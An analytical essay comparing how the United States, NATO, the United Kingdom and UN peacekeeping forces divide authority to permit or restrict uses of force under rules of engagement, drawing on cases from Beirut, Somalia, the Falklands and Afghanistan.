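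Both sample messages have six numbered paragraphs. Judging by their contents, paragraphs 1 and 2 give the political situation and military policy, and paragraph 3 contains the new measures. The explanatory notes are not legible in the released copy, but the instruction's outline for messages under the domestic rules labels the last three paragraphs, and the samples fit it. Paragraph 4 is for cancelled measures, paragraph 5 for earlier measures that remain in force, and paragraph 6 for remarks.

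| Measure | What the task force must do | Serial One | Serial Two | How far the text shows this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 257 | Stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts | Imposed | Lifted | The message gives the distance; the remarks confirm that the limit has ended |
| 340 | Warn American merchant ships and direct them away | Imposed | Kept | Inferred from the remarks; the measure itself reads only "US merships only" |
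| 249 Alfa | Keep Orange's combatants in sight | Not used | Added | Spelled out |
| 288 | Warn off intruding Orange forces and report immediately | Not used | Added | Spelled out |

"Alfa" after 249 probably selects one of several options under that number, but the options are not legible. The words "US merships only" also suggest that the drafter could choose to have measure 340 cover other ships.

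The layout could cause a dangerous misunderstanding. Paragraph 4 of Serial Two lists cancelled measures, including one for the task force to remain outside 50 nautical miles of the Yellow and Purple coasts. An officer who did not know that the paragraph lists cancelled measures would take this as an order to stay away, which is the opposite of what Southern Command means. The cancellation of the limit appears in plain language only in the remarks. Serial One does not spell out measure 340, although the instruction requires drafters to spell out every measure.

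All four measures have numbers above 200, so Southern Command does not need the Secretary's approval for any of them. It still sends copies to the Secretary, the Chairman and 18 other offices and commands. The copies to the Secretary and the Chairman probably also serve as the notice that a combatant commander must give them. The task force has to acknowledge each message.

While measure 257 is in force, the task force commander may keep his ships 60 miles out for a margin, but he may not let them approach to 40. Once Southern Command lifts the limit, he could in principle impose his own, because 257 is a delegated measure. He would have to make sure his ships could still see Orange's fighters, since Serial Two requires them to keep watch.

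Of the four measures, only 257 is plainly a restriction, and it limits where ships may sail, not what force they may use. The other three assign tasks, so they fit poorly with the handbook's label "restrictive" and with the letter's description of such measures as limits on force. Measure 288 comes closest to that description, because in the sample the task force is to use all means short of armed force. But none of the four appears to authorise an act that needs higher approval. A commander may ordinarily watch foreign forces from international waters and warn ships by radio without it.

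The numbers in the samples may not all match the 2005 list. Measure 288, on warning off foreign forces, falls between the heading for measures on civilians and the spare numbers that follow the heading for information operations, and neither heading obviously covers it. The drafters may have copied the samples from an earlier edition, or a heading in between may be illegible. If they reused old samples, the number 110 on the request for pepper spray is weaker evidence about the present measures numbered in the 100s, although the request would still show a task force asking a combatant commander for permission.

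### Powers outside the numbered list

An officer who knew every supplemental measure would still not know everything that needs higher approval. Other parts of the instruction reserve particular decisions in ordinary prose:

| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Authorise collective self-defence, which covers designated foreign forces, people and property | President or Secretary of Defense |
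| Approve maritime interception operations | Secretary of Defense, within the department |
| Order troops to evacuate civilians from a foreign country | Secretary of Defense |
| Use e-mail or web pages for psychological operations | Secretary of Defense |
| Use deception that involves breaking into computer or communications networks | Secretary of Defense |
| Carry out offensive information operations that affect foreign safety or navigation devices in peacetime | Secretary of Defense |
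| Accompany police on counterdrug operations in the field | Secretary of Defense |
| Place American troops under a multinational force's rules for the mission | Secretary of Defense |
| Let troops under another government agency's direct control follow that agency's rules | Secretary of Defense |
| Grant asylum | President or Secretary of State |

Some of these decisions may also appear as numbered measures on the blacked-out lists, just as Measure 009 appears both on the Secretary's list and in the text of the evacuation enclosure. The authority to declare a force hostile also belongs with these powers, but the department blacked out the paragraph that assigns it.

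Maritime interception shows why the prose and the list have to be read together. Subordinate commanders may use measures in the 300s without asking, and these include a group of interception measures. But only the Secretary may approve an interception operation. A delegated interception measure can therefore only help to regulate an operation that the Secretary has already approved, and a captain cannot take it as permission to begin stopping ships.

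Combatant commanders, and subordinates to whom they delegate the power, may conduct tactical deception without the Secretary's approval. But they must submit a plan for the Chairman's review if it meets any of seven criteria, for example if it might misrepresent the intentions of American foreign policy, expose a sensitive capability, or look like hostile intent to another country. A plan that involves intruding on a computer network also needs the Secretary's authorisation.

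In an evacuation, the ambassador decides whether American government employees and their families must leave, and the Secretary of Defense orders the military mission. The ambassador and the combatant commander coordinate on the rules of engagement, but the military chain of command gives final approval. Neither the ambassador nor the troops may force a private American citizen to leave.

Commanders also have standing authority to take some measures, even where a similar act would need approval from the President or the Secretary. American warships have a duty to repress piracy in international waters, whatever flag the victim flies. While they do so, unit self-defence extends to the people and vessels they are helping. An American captain may therefore defend a Greek freighter against pirates without asking anyone, but may defend it against a foreign navy only if the President or the Secretary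 has authorised collective self-defence that covers it.

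## How NATO, the United Kingdom and the United Nations divide these powers

When several countries fight together, each government wants a say over what the common force may do. In NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, governments have that say through the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat and which decides by consensus.

NATO's standing document on rules of engagement is MC 362/1, issued in July 2003. The *NATO Legal Deskbook* (Bumgardner, Cassatella and colleagues, 2010), an unofficial guide for the alliance's lawyers, describes it as a mixture of policy, procedure and a catalogue of rules. The catalogue covers land, sea and air forces, from peacetime up to armed conflict. Rule 331, for example, authorises non-deadly force against people who interfere with NATO-led personnel during the mission. Rule 321 authorises riot control agents for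 crowd control, subject to any restrictions the order refers to.

The operations staff drafts the rules for a mission, and lawyers check the draft against international law, the political mandate and the laws and policies of the member states. Rules for a contingency plan go to the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, and rules for an operation plan go to the Council. The deskbook lists the Defence Planning Committee alongside the Council. The Council considers the plan and its rules as separate documents, so it could presumably accept a plan but refuse one of the proposed rules.

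NATO commanders may not exceed the rules that the Council approves. Within those rules, commanders judge whether to use force at all, and authorised commanders may generally withhold rules from their subordinates or restrict them further. A commander who finds the rules too restrictive must submit a formal request, known as a ROEREQ, because only the Council can change them. In the American system, a combatant commander can probably authorise a task force to use pepper spray on his own authority, whereas a NATO commander can do so only if the Council has already approved a rule that covers it.

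Waiting for every member government to agree could take too long in a crisis. MC 362/1 therefore provides for "dormant" rules, which the Council approves in advance but which take effect only if a particular contingency occurs.

The deskbook does not specify what a commander may do in situations the rules do not cover. It suggests that anything beyond self-defence is prohibited unless authorised, since nearly all its sample rules end in "is authorised" and only the Council can add to them. This evidence is not conclusive, because the deskbook also says that rules may limit force as well as authorise it, and a limit is only necessary if troops already have some freedom to act. A careful commander would ask before acting in a situation the rules do not cover.

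Forces keep the right of self-defence even where the rules of engagement are silent, and NATO leaves that right to national law. But the allies disagree about where self-defence ends. Under MC 362/1, attacks on forces that show hostile intent but pose no imminent threat of attack must be authorised for the mission, through rule 421. American rules treat the response to hostile intent as self-defence, and the United States interprets "imminent" loosely. An American pilot might therefore think he needs no permission to attack an aircraft, while an allied pilot beside him checks whether rule 421 has been authorised.

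### National caveats

Once the Council has approved a set of rules, each member state must apply them to its own forces. It may issue its own version, provided it respects NATO's. It may also attach a national caveat, which restricts what its forces will do under the common rules.

Bumgardner and colleagues list several grounds for caveats. A state's own law may forbid the act, or the state may have treaty obligations that its allies don't share. It may also read a United Nations mandate differently from its allies. Some caveats are matters of policy, such as a refusal to use tear gas or rubber bullets, or to send troops to a particular part of the country. Others reflect a lack of equipment or skill.

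If NATO's baseline is restrictive, we can adapt the earlier formula to show what one state's contingent may do to accomplish the mission:

Allowed = (Lawful ∩ Approved by the Council) − Restricted by commanders − National caveats

Suppose the Council has approved tear gas and the NATO commander has not restricted it. A company from a country with a caveat against tear gas still may not use it. The commander cannot lift the caveat, because it comes from a government outside his chain of command. He can only send a company without such a caveat to the riot, so he needs to know about the caveat in time. MC 362/1 therefore calls on states to give notice when their laws or policies differ from the approved rules, and the deskbook advises planners to record the differences in the rules annex.

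Protecting property is a common source of trouble because national rules differ. According to the deskbook, the United States and some other countries allow force to defend designated property, while others never allow deadly force for that purpose. Britain and Canada rule it out at home but may permit it abroad in tightly controlled circumstances. Sentries from different allied countries guarding the same depot could therefore be under different rules about whether they may shoot a man stealing missiles.

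The legal weight of the rules also varies. In some countries they are orders, and a soldier who breaks them can be punished. In others they are guidance with little legal effect of their own.

When American troops serve under a multinational force's rules that seem to conflict with the American view of self-defence, commanders refer the matter up the American chain of command. According to *Rules of Engagement*, the troops keep to American rules until they get an answer.

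These differences still cause difficulty. Kohanets's *NATO Could Soon Let Allies Shoot Down Russian Jets Without Warning* cites a report in The Telegraph that NATO defence chiefs were drafting a single set of guidelines to remove inconsistencies between members' rules. Their talks concerned Russian aircraft carrying missiles over allied airspace.

### The United Kingdom

British doctrine calls rules of engagement one of the key means of political control over the use of force. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) sets out the chain of authority, starting with the Prime Minister, who can decide alone to commit the armed forces but normally acts with the agreement of Cabinet colleagues, sometimes after a debate in Parliament. The Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, turns the decision into a directive to a joint commander. For operations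 overseas, that commander is the Chief of Joint Operations, who issues a mission directive to the task force commander.

The rules for an operation form a "profile", which may be an annex to the Chief of the Defence Staff's directive. Head Military Strategic Effects, another senior office in the ministry, may also issue it separately. According to the doctrine's passage on profiles, the rules reach the task force from the strategic level, above the joint commander. The passage does not specify which minister approves profiles, or whether a minister approves each one.

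British forces have no standing permission to attack, because offensive force always requires a profile for the particular operation. This resembles a restrictive baseline, at least for offensive force. The profile sets out the circumstances in which forces may attack, and a separate targeting directive lists the approved kinds of target and explains how to attack them. Together they state who may approve an attack, whether he may delegate that authority, and how far down, so a British officer must check them before delegating his power to approve targets.

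Under the doctrine, a commander who learns of a new weapon, or a new use for an old one, should seek legal and policy advice, because the weapon or use may fall outside the profile or the targeting directive. An American commander could normally use a lawful new weapon without asking.

The best public evidence on the power to restrict rules of engagement comes from the Falklands War of 1982. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British forces, had rules from London that allowed his commanders to fire back if attacked. He tightened them because he feared that a premature start to the fighting would cause confusion and loss of control. "I had, in effect, taken away some of my commanders' right of self-defence," he wrote in a passage that Bumgardner and colleagues quote.

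An American admiral could not have restricted unit self-defence in this way. Canada is closer to Woodward's position. Its manual on the use of force, which the deskbook also quotes, lets commanders order units not to respond to an imminent threat. Woodward's decision is a single case from more than forty years ago, so it does not establish how much a British commander may restrict unit self-defence today.

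### Rules as a menu

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009) makes the choice between permitting and prohibiting visible on the page. Its drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American forces. They divided military activity into numbered series, most of which offer a set of lettered options that run from a prohibition to increasingly broad permissions. Series 23, on warning shots, has four:

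- 23A prohibits warning shots;
- 23B permits them in the vicinity of elements that the drafter specifies;
- 23C permits them to compel compliance with instructions that the drafter specifies;
- 23D permits them without either limit.

The remaining letters are spare. Staff planning a mission choose the rule they want and fill in the blanks, which the handbook marks "SPECIFY".

Cole and colleagues adopted a restrictive baseline. If the rules do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority to take it, beyond individual and unit self-defence. Leaving out the whole 23 series would therefore prohibit warning shots by default. The explicit prohibition in 23A is still useful because the handbook also provides that authority to use deadly force includes all lesser degrees of force that the law permits. Without 23A, a captain with authority to use deadly force for his mission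 could argue that it includes firing a shot across the bows.

The handbook makes exceptions to its baseline. Ships and aircraft need no rule to exercise ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight. Troops may also use direct fire and observed indirect fire unless a rule restricts them. Unobserved indirect fire needs a permission such as rule 27B. The infantry captain from the earlier example would therefore need permission under the Sanremo rules to fire his mortars without an observer, while the American rules would allow it unless someone stopped him.

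Every set of rules must include rules on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if those rules are prohibitions. If a mission goes beyond self-defence, drafters must also include a rule on using force to accomplish it. In an armed conflict, they must include rules on military objectives and neutrals.

A senior commander can "retain" a rule, so that subordinates have it in their orders but may use it only with his specific approval. He may give that approval case by case, or for a period, an area or a mission. NATO's dormant rules are similar, but an event triggers them rather than a commander's decision. Commanders may restrict the rules they receive but may not authorise their forces to exceed them.

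The handbook deliberately includes inconsistent options, and coalition partners are not expected to choose the same ones. It places more importance on each country telling the force commander which rules it has chosen, and recommends a matrix that sets out every partner's rules side by side.

Its successor, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2022), is also a guide to drafting national and multinational rules for training, exercises, war games and operations. The Sanremo menu has no series for autonomous or uncrewed weapons, though a drafter could write one under a spare number. The closest series, number 31, covers target identification. It can require a person to identify a target by sight alone or by sight combined with other means, such as thermal imaging or an electronic signal that distinguishes friend from foe.

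### United Nations peacekeeping

In a United Nations operation, the mandate sets the outer limit on the use of force. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes peacekeeping, in which the parties consent and peacekeepers use force only in self-defence, from peace enforcement. An enforcement mission does not need the parties' consent, and its mandate usually allows "all necessary measures". Someone must interpret the mandate so that the troops stay within it. If the Security Council has authorised force only in self-defence, no one in the mission can authorise enforcement by writing a more permissive rule.

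The United Nations approves the rules within the mandate. Cole and colleagues cite it as an example of an international organisation whose governing body authorises rules under its own procedures and with national agreement. They do not name the official who signs the rules.

The handbook's general rule for commanders would let a United Nations force commander narrow the approved rules but not widen them. A commander who finds the rules unsuitable must ask for a change at once. The handbook also expects the higher authorities in each contributing country to approve the rules for that country's troops, so the force commander faces national restrictions much as a NATO commander does. These are general principles for multinational forces, and a particular mission's procedures may differ.

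### Warning shots at an approaching boat

Suppose a frigate is patrolling international waters off a country in a civil war. A small motorboat approaches and ignores radio calls. Nobody on the frigate has seen a weapon, and the captain does not believe an attack is imminent, but he wants the boat to stay 500 metres away and considers firing into the water ahead of it.

If the frigate is American and under national command, the captain may fire without asking, unless someone has reserved or restricted warning shots.

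In a NATO force, the captain would check the maritime appendix to the rules, which normally gives guidance on warning shots. He may fire them if the Council has approved warning shots, no commander has withheld the rule, and his government has no caveat against it. If his commander has withheld the rule, the commander can release it. If the Council never approved it, the commander can only send a request up the chain of command, and the answer will come long after the boat has arrived.

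On a United Nations mission that used the Sanremo menu, rule 23C would fit the case well. The drafter could specify an instruction to stay 500 metres from the ship, and the captain could fire warning shots to enforce it. The force commander could limit the shots to daylight, but could not replace 23A with 23C on his own authority. If the rules did not mention warning shots, the captain would have to assume that he could not fire them for this purpose.

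If the boat's crew uncover a rocket launcher and aim it at the frigate, the captain no longer needs a Series 23 rule to fire a warning shot, because that series covers warning shots only outside self-defence. Under the handbook, he should try less harmful options first, including a warning shot, if he has time. Without a Series 23 permission, a captain may therefore have to wait to fire a warning until he believes an attack is imminent, when he has the least time to see whether it works. The American captain could have fired a warning earlier, but he might have frightened a harmless fisherman whose radio was broken.

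### The arrangements compared

The evidence for these arrangements is uneven. The American row in the table below draws on the released instruction, but its entry on reserved acts relies partly on *Rules of Engagement*, a secondary account of lists that remain classified. The NATO row relies entirely on secondary sources. Bumgardner and colleagues call MC 362/1 unclassified but warn that people outside NATO may not have access to the documents they quote. The rules for actual operations are classified. The British row combines published doctrine with Woodward's recollection, and the United Nations row is based on general guidance rather than the organisation's own rules.

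| Force | Baseline beyond self-defence | Authority to permit | Authority to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, abroad | Permissive | President, Secretary of Defense or combatant commander for reserved acts; no approval needed for other lawful acts | Commanders at every level, with notice to the Secretary if he approved the rule |
| NATO | Probably restrictive | North Atlantic Council | Authorised commanders; each contributing state for its own forces |
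| United Kingdom | Restrictive for offensive force | Strategic level, through the profile for the operation; approving minister not specified | Commander of the force, on the evidence of 1982 |
| United Nations peacekeeping | Restrictive, if the mission follows the Sanremo model | The United Nations, within the Security Council's mandate | Force commander, under the same model; each contributing state for its own troops |

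## Why permission is held high and restraint left low

In all the arrangements compared above, commanders may tighten the rules for their own forces but need someone more senior to loosen them. The case for this division rests on four premises:

1. Unwanted escalation costs more than a missed opportunity.
2. Senior authorities see the political consequences of using force, while local commanders see the facts.
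3. Forces can still defend themselves while they wait for permission.
4. An extra restriction added lower down does little harm.

If all four hold, sending a request up the chain of command does little harm, the person who decides it can judge the political risks, and no one needs to stop a cautious captain from being even more cautious.

### Escalation and missed opportunities

Fear of escalation shaped the American rules early on. During the Korean War, Washington ordered General Douglas MacArthur to keep his bombers out of Chinese airspace and away from a dam on the Yalu River. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn (2016), an army lawyer who worked on a draft revision of the standing rules, says these orders were meant to keep China from intervening directly and the war from turning nuclear. In the 1980s the rules still mainly concerned the navy, and American and Soviet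 ships routinely shadowed each other. A captain who overreacted to a minor provocation might have started a world war, which would have been far worse than missing a chance to sink a ship.

But failing to act can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The official investigation concluded that the rules had allowed the ship to defend itself before the first hit. The next year another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Both crews were making decisions about self-defence, so keeping mission permissions in Washington would not have prevented either disaster.

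*Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994), a thesis on how soldiers learn the rules, describes the same two dangers on land. Troops may hesitate and lose their own lives and their comrades', or fire too readily and kill the people they came to help. Either mistake can end a mission. The United States pulled its Marines out of Lebanon within months of the 1983 truck bomb that killed 241 Americans in Beirut. In 1993, within days of a battle in Somalia that killed 18 Americans, it announced a deadline for leaving the country.

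Even if escalation is much the costlier outcome, its likelihood matters as well. Reserving a permission for a senior authority is worthwhile if:

(p_local − p_senior) × E > q × M

Here *p_local* is the chance that an act causes unwanted escalation when the local commander decides, and *p_senior* is the chance when the senior authority decides. *E* is the harm from escalation, *q* is the chance that delay or refusal wastes a good opportunity, and *M* is the harm from wasting it.

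Suppose escalation is 100 times as harmful as a missed opportunity, so that *E* is 100 and *M* is 1. If senior review cuts the chance of escalation from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it prevents 1 unit of harm on average. If delay and refusal waste 30 per cent of good opportunities, they cause 0.3 units of harm, and the permission should stay high. But if senior review cuts the chance only from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it prevents 0.1 units of harm and causes three times as much. The numbers are invented, but the severity of escalation can't by itself justify reserving an act to senior officials, who must also be noticeably better at deciding when to allow it.

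### What each level can see

A senior official may know about secret negotiations, an ally's private warning or what a rival government would treat as an act of war. A frigate captain knows none of this, but can see whether the boat in front of him is carrying nets or rockets. It makes sense for the official to judge the politics and the captain to judge whether the boat is a threat, as long as the official's answer arrives in time.

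Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reported that high-ranking officers could now attack without White House approval, as long as the target already had an official terrorist designation. Delay was one reason for the change. According to an unnamed defence official, military leaders felt that the previous administration had been too involved in approving strikes and too slow to act against fleeting targets.

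The new arrangement delegates authority in advance and divides the decision sensibly. Officials in Washington decide which groups the military may attack, which is largely a political judgment. The officer then decides whether a particular strike fits, which depends on facts those officials may not have. NATO's dormant rules work on a similar principle.

However, decisions made in advance go out of date. Huntley, a navy lawyer, traces this problem through the American missions in Lebanon and Somalia in *Balancing Self-Defense and Mission Accomplishment in International Intervention* (2014). The Marines who entered Lebanon in 1982 received peacetime rules because planners expected a "relatively benign environment" in which the Lebanese army would protect them. By the end of September 1983, none of the conditions behind the original mission still held, but the Marines at Beirut airport had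 the same rules. Delegating in advance only works if someone checks that the assumptions remain true. The troops are usually best placed to notice a change, but their reports have to go up the same slow chain as their requests.

Senior officials can also be wrong. Les Aspin, the Secretary of Defense in 1993, did not approve a request to send tanks and armoured vehicles to Somalia. After the battle that killed 18 Americans that October, many people believed the vehicles would have saved lives, and Aspin resigned in part to accept responsibility. His decision was about equipment, but refusing a request for permission can go wrong in the same way.

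### Which kinds of self-defence a commander can limit

The right of self-defence is supposed to make waiting for permission tolerable. The American standing rules recognise four kinds of self-defence, and commanders' power over them varies by kind.

| Kind | Whom or what it protects | Who may exercise it | May a commander limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | The United States, its forces and, in some circumstances, its citizens, their property and American commercial assets | Unit commanders with delegated authority | The detailed guidance is classified |
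| Unit | The unit and other American forces nearby | The unit commander, always | No, according to the rules |
| Individual | The service member and other American forces nearby | Every service member, unless the unit commander directs otherwise | Yes, when the member is acting as part of a unit |
| Collective | Designated foreign forces, or designated foreign nationals and their property | Forces with authority from the President or the Secretary of Defense | Probably, as with other authority the Secretary grants |

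A supplemental measure can therefore limit a soldier's self-defence without limiting the unit's. Suppose a crowd starts throwing stones at the company guarding the food store. The captain may order his soldiers not to shoot unless a sergeant tells them to, because one frightened private could turn a scuffle into a massacre. The captain is still responsible for defending the whole company, including that private.

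Some military lawyers think such an order is unlawful because they regard self-preservation as a natural right that soldiers keep when they enlist. The 2000 edition of the standing rules gave them some support by calling individual self-defence an "inherent right", but the 2005 edition made it part of unit self-defence. Corn agrees with the 2005 change because he thinks a soldier on a mission uses force as an agent of the state, much as a police officer does, so the state may set the conditions for using it.

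He illustrates the dispute with the case of Michael Behenna, an army lieutenant who shot and killed a detainee during an unauthorised interrogation in Iraq. Behenna had been pointing a pistol at the man and threatening to kill him. He claimed self-defence, saying the detainee had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the weapon. In 2012 a military appeals court held that Behenna had lost the right to self-defence by unlawfully threatening the man with deadly force. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, arguing that troops in a combat zone should not automatically lose the right because their conduct was unauthorised. The appeals court's ruling shows that the right has limits, but it concerned a soldier's own crime, so it does not settle whether a commander may order a soldier who is acting lawfully to hold fire.

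Corn also doubts that the law obliges commanders to defend their units. He argues that a government may give them that duty as a matter of policy but could choose not to. If he is right, American units can defend themselves while they wait because their superiors have promised that they may, and other forces may get a weaker promise. Admiral Woodward's commanders in the Falklands, for example, lost part of that promise.

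Even a firm right of self-defence may be of little use to an unprepared sentry. The Marines at Beirut airport had that right throughout. Under their instruction card, they were to keep a loaded magazine in the weapon but no round in the chamber unless an officer ordered it or they had to act in immediate self-defence. When a truck bomb drove through the wire on 23 October 1983, neither of the nearby sentries had a magazine in his rifle, contrary to the card, according to Martins. One of them loaded and chambered a round but did not fire.

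Guards at the American and British diplomatic buildings in Beirut carried a different card, issued after a car bomb hit the American embassy that April. It explicitly treated an attempt to break through a barrier as a hostile act. Huntley reports that nobody asked to give the airport Marines the same wording until after the October bombing. The combatant commander replied that the rules on self-defence already allowed them to treat such an attempt as hostile. He may well have been right, but a sentry with seconds to decide would have benefited from having it in writing. Such confirmation can seem unnecessary when the baseline is permissive, but it helps people who might otherwise hesitate.

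### When self-defence replaces a permission

Self-defence may offer too little protection to a unit waiting for permission, but it can also be so broad that the unit has no need to wait. A unit that wants to attack someone who may become dangerous later can ask for mission permission, which may take hours and end in refusal. Or the commander can conclude that the person has already shown hostile intent and attack immediately in self-defence. The slower and less certain approval is, the more tempting it is to call the attack self-defence.

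The American reading of "imminent" is loose enough for units to justify some attacks as self-defence instead of asking higher headquarters for authority. NATO's definition is much narrower and requires the need for defence to be "manifest, instant, and overwhelming". One military lawyer told Corn that when a threat in Afghanistan was not imminent in NATO's sense, units frequently did not request authority under NATO's 421 rules. They read hostile intent and imminence broadly and called the attacks self-defence.

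Judging intent is hard even for a commander trying to apply the rules faithfully. Huntley gives the example of a man who uses his mobile phone when a patrol enters a town. He may be about to detonate a bomb under the patrol, or asking whether to bring home milk. The soldiers have to decide from his behaviour, recent intelligence and their experience of attacks in the area. If they read hostile intent broadly, they will attack more people who pose no threat.

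Rules written by headquarters can also blur the line between self-defence and a declaration of hostility. For the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, the Marines' orders declared no force hostile and limited them to self-defence. But the orders also treated anyone in the area who openly carried arms as committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Corn points out that this allowed Marines to attack a whole class of people on sight, nearly as a declaration of hostility would have. He also reports that some units in the recent wars used "baited self-defense", drawing insurgents out so that they could respond under the rules on self-defence.

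Corn's evidence comes largely from interviews and from articles by other military lawyers, so it cannot establish how often this happened. He also accepts that the law of armed conflict would have justified the vast majority of these attacks on other grounds. The most direct harm is to control, since a headquarters that has reserved a decision may never learn that the decision was needed. The habit can also spread to missions where the law is less permissive. A military lawyer told Corn that soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division arrived in Haiti for a relief operation in 2010 with an overly aggressive view of self-defence brought from Afghanistan.

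Collective self-defence can also be used in place of a mission permission. In September 1983 President Reagan approved naval gunfire and air strikes to support the Lebanese army against a Druze militia. The message to the force classed this as self-defence and stated that neither the mission nor the rules had changed. But the Marines had gone to Lebanon to help separate the factions, and the United States was now shelling one of them. Attacks on American forces increased markedly. The decision was made at the level where the politics should have been clearest, but calling it self-defence made a major change of policy look minor.

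Corn would narrow the standing rules. Under his sample wording, soldiers and units could use deadly force only as a last resort, against a violent act or imminent threat likely to cause death or grievous bodily harm. Interference with the mission would no longer justify deadly force. He would prefer to issue even these rules as supplemental measures for each mission, although he concedes reasonable grounds for permanent ones, given how many threats American forces face abroad.

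His proposal would make it harder to avoid asking for permission, so troops would make more requests. Unless someone speeds up approvals or delegates more of them in advance, troops would wait longer with less freedom to protect themselves.

### Restrictions that pile up

A single restriction often does little harm. A battalion commander who bans night patrols because his soldiers lack night-vision equipment can probably judge the risk better than anyone in Washington. But each headquarters considers only its own restriction, and the soldiers have to obey all of them.

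Suppose five headquarters above a company each add a rule that excludes one in ten otherwise permitted mortar missions. If the rules operate independently, the company keeps 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of its missions. With nine headquarters, it keeps about 39 per cent, so the commanders have together forbidden most of the company's mortar missions, although none of them chose to.

In practice, restrictions overlap, which reduces the loss, but some combine badly. If one headquarters requires an observer to see every target and another keeps patrols inside the base after dark, the company may have no mortar fire at night. The duty to notify the Secretary of restrictions does not solve this, because someone still has to compare the notices and spot the gap. A superior who foresees the problem can prevent it by withholding the power to add certain restrictions.

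Opponents also watch what troops are allowed to do. In May 1993 the commander of the United Nations force in Somalia allowed his troops to fire without provocation at armed militias, crew-served weapons and the small trucks that carried them. The following January, Somalis said that Marine snipers firing at a man on one of these trucks had killed a pregnant woman. Investigators could not confirm this, and reports held that the Marines had acted within the rules. The rules changed anyway, so that troops could attack the weapons only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. According to Huntley, the heavy weapons reappeared on the streets of Mogadishu immediately. He gives no count of attacks before and after, so the case is better evidence that the militias noticed the restriction than that it led to deaths.

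### Restraint in Afghanistan

General McChrystal's directive of July 2009 was a much more deliberate restriction. President Hamid Karzai of Afghanistan and other governments had criticised air strikes that killed civilians in compounds. Under the usual rules, troops who came under fire from a compound could call in an air strike to defend themselves. The directive limited when they could call in such strikes on houses and compounds, though it stated that it did not prevent commanders from protecting their troops in self-defence.

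McChrystal was a commander in the field, but he restricted his forces largely because of the political damage that civilian deaths were doing. This doesn't quite fit the idea that senior officials see the politics and commanders see the facts. The restriction wasn't trivial either, because he was asking soldiers to accept more risk in some firefights in return for safer civilians and, eventually, a better chance of success.

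Huntley also reports that civilian casualties fell after the directive, but he cites a legal study by Christopher Amore, who concluded that "courageous restraint", as supporters called the policy, led to more insurgent violence, more civilian casualties and greater danger for American troops. They may disagree partly because they count different deaths. The directive governed only the international force, so that force's air strikes could kill fewer civilians while insurgents killed more. The United States was also sending many more troops to Afghanistan at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of any rise in American deaths the rules caused.

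There is some evidence that restraint can protect troops in the longer run. Huntley cites a 2010 working paper on civilian casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq, in which Luke Condra and colleagues found "strong evidence of a revenge effect" in Afghanistan. If killing civilians provokes later attacks, a soldier who does without an air strike may protect other soldiers from them.

Some officers have drawn the opposite lesson from experience. When a single mortar round landed in his compound in Iraq in 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Sassaman answered with 28 artillery shells, 42 mortar rounds and two air strikes. He later said that his unit "just didn't get hit after that". His account covers his unit's safety, but not the bombardment's effect on local support for the Americans.

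General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal's directive in 2010, and General John Allen issued another in 2011. Huntley describes both as less restrictive than McChrystal's, though they still stressed protecting civilians. Allen told his forces to consider every use of force carefully, and added that his direction "in no way compromises" the right of self-defence. These revisions give one reason to leave restraint with commanders, who can usually lift the restrictions they impose and so correct a mistake without waiting for a decision from a distant capital.

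### What soldiers can apply under stress

Whoever issues a rule, the person applying it may be frightened, tired and short of time. Martins argues that the military had been treating rules of engagement like legislation, with headquarters drafting a text, lawyers interpreting it and courts-martial punishing those who broke it. But a soldier under fire falls back on whatever repeated training or powerful experience has fixed in his mind, rather than working through a text. Martins therefore wanted a short set of standing rules that soldiers would practise in realistic scenarios, with a standard format for adding rules for a particular operation.

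One of his cases involves James Mowris, an army specialist in Somalia. In February 1993 his platoon was searching a village for weapons when its leader saw two men running and ordered a chase. He and a sergeant fired into the air to make them stop. Mowris followed one of the men into the bushes and fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt. The man, Osman Asir, died. A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, but the officer who had convened it later set the conviction aside. The members of the court criticised the platoon's leaders for using warning shots against people suspected only because they were running away.

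The soldiers in the platoon had received no training on the written rules and did not understand them, so another paragraph about warning shots would hardly have helped. A late restriction is particularly risky because a soldier who has not absorbed it may break it and face trial, whereas a soldier who has not absorbed a new permission carries on as before. Soldiers who do remember the restrictions may look for ways around them if they think the rules are too strict. Martins reports that American troops in Vietnam engaged in "creative application" of rules meant to protect civilians.

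The cases suggest that commanders should count the training time each restriction requires as one of its drawbacks, but so few cases can't show how many rules a soldier can remember.

### The dispute of 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's objection to restrictive rules in effect denies two of the premises, because he thinks that missed opportunities have serious consequences and that added restrictions do real harm. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that he complained in a 2024 book of "academic rules of engagement" that tied the hands of American troops. In his speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US*.

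Hegseth's best-known remark, on 2 March 2026, was about the air campaign against Iran. *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*, a hostile New Republic article, printed the fuller passage, in which he said the campaign was going ahead "with maximum authorities" just before he dismissed "stupid rules of engagement". In military language an authority is a power to do something, so the phrase suggests that commanders had been given broad permissions in advance, not that they had no rules. The division of authority remains when a Secretary releases reserved measures wholesale, because he is using his own power over them, but he gives up the chance to consider each case.

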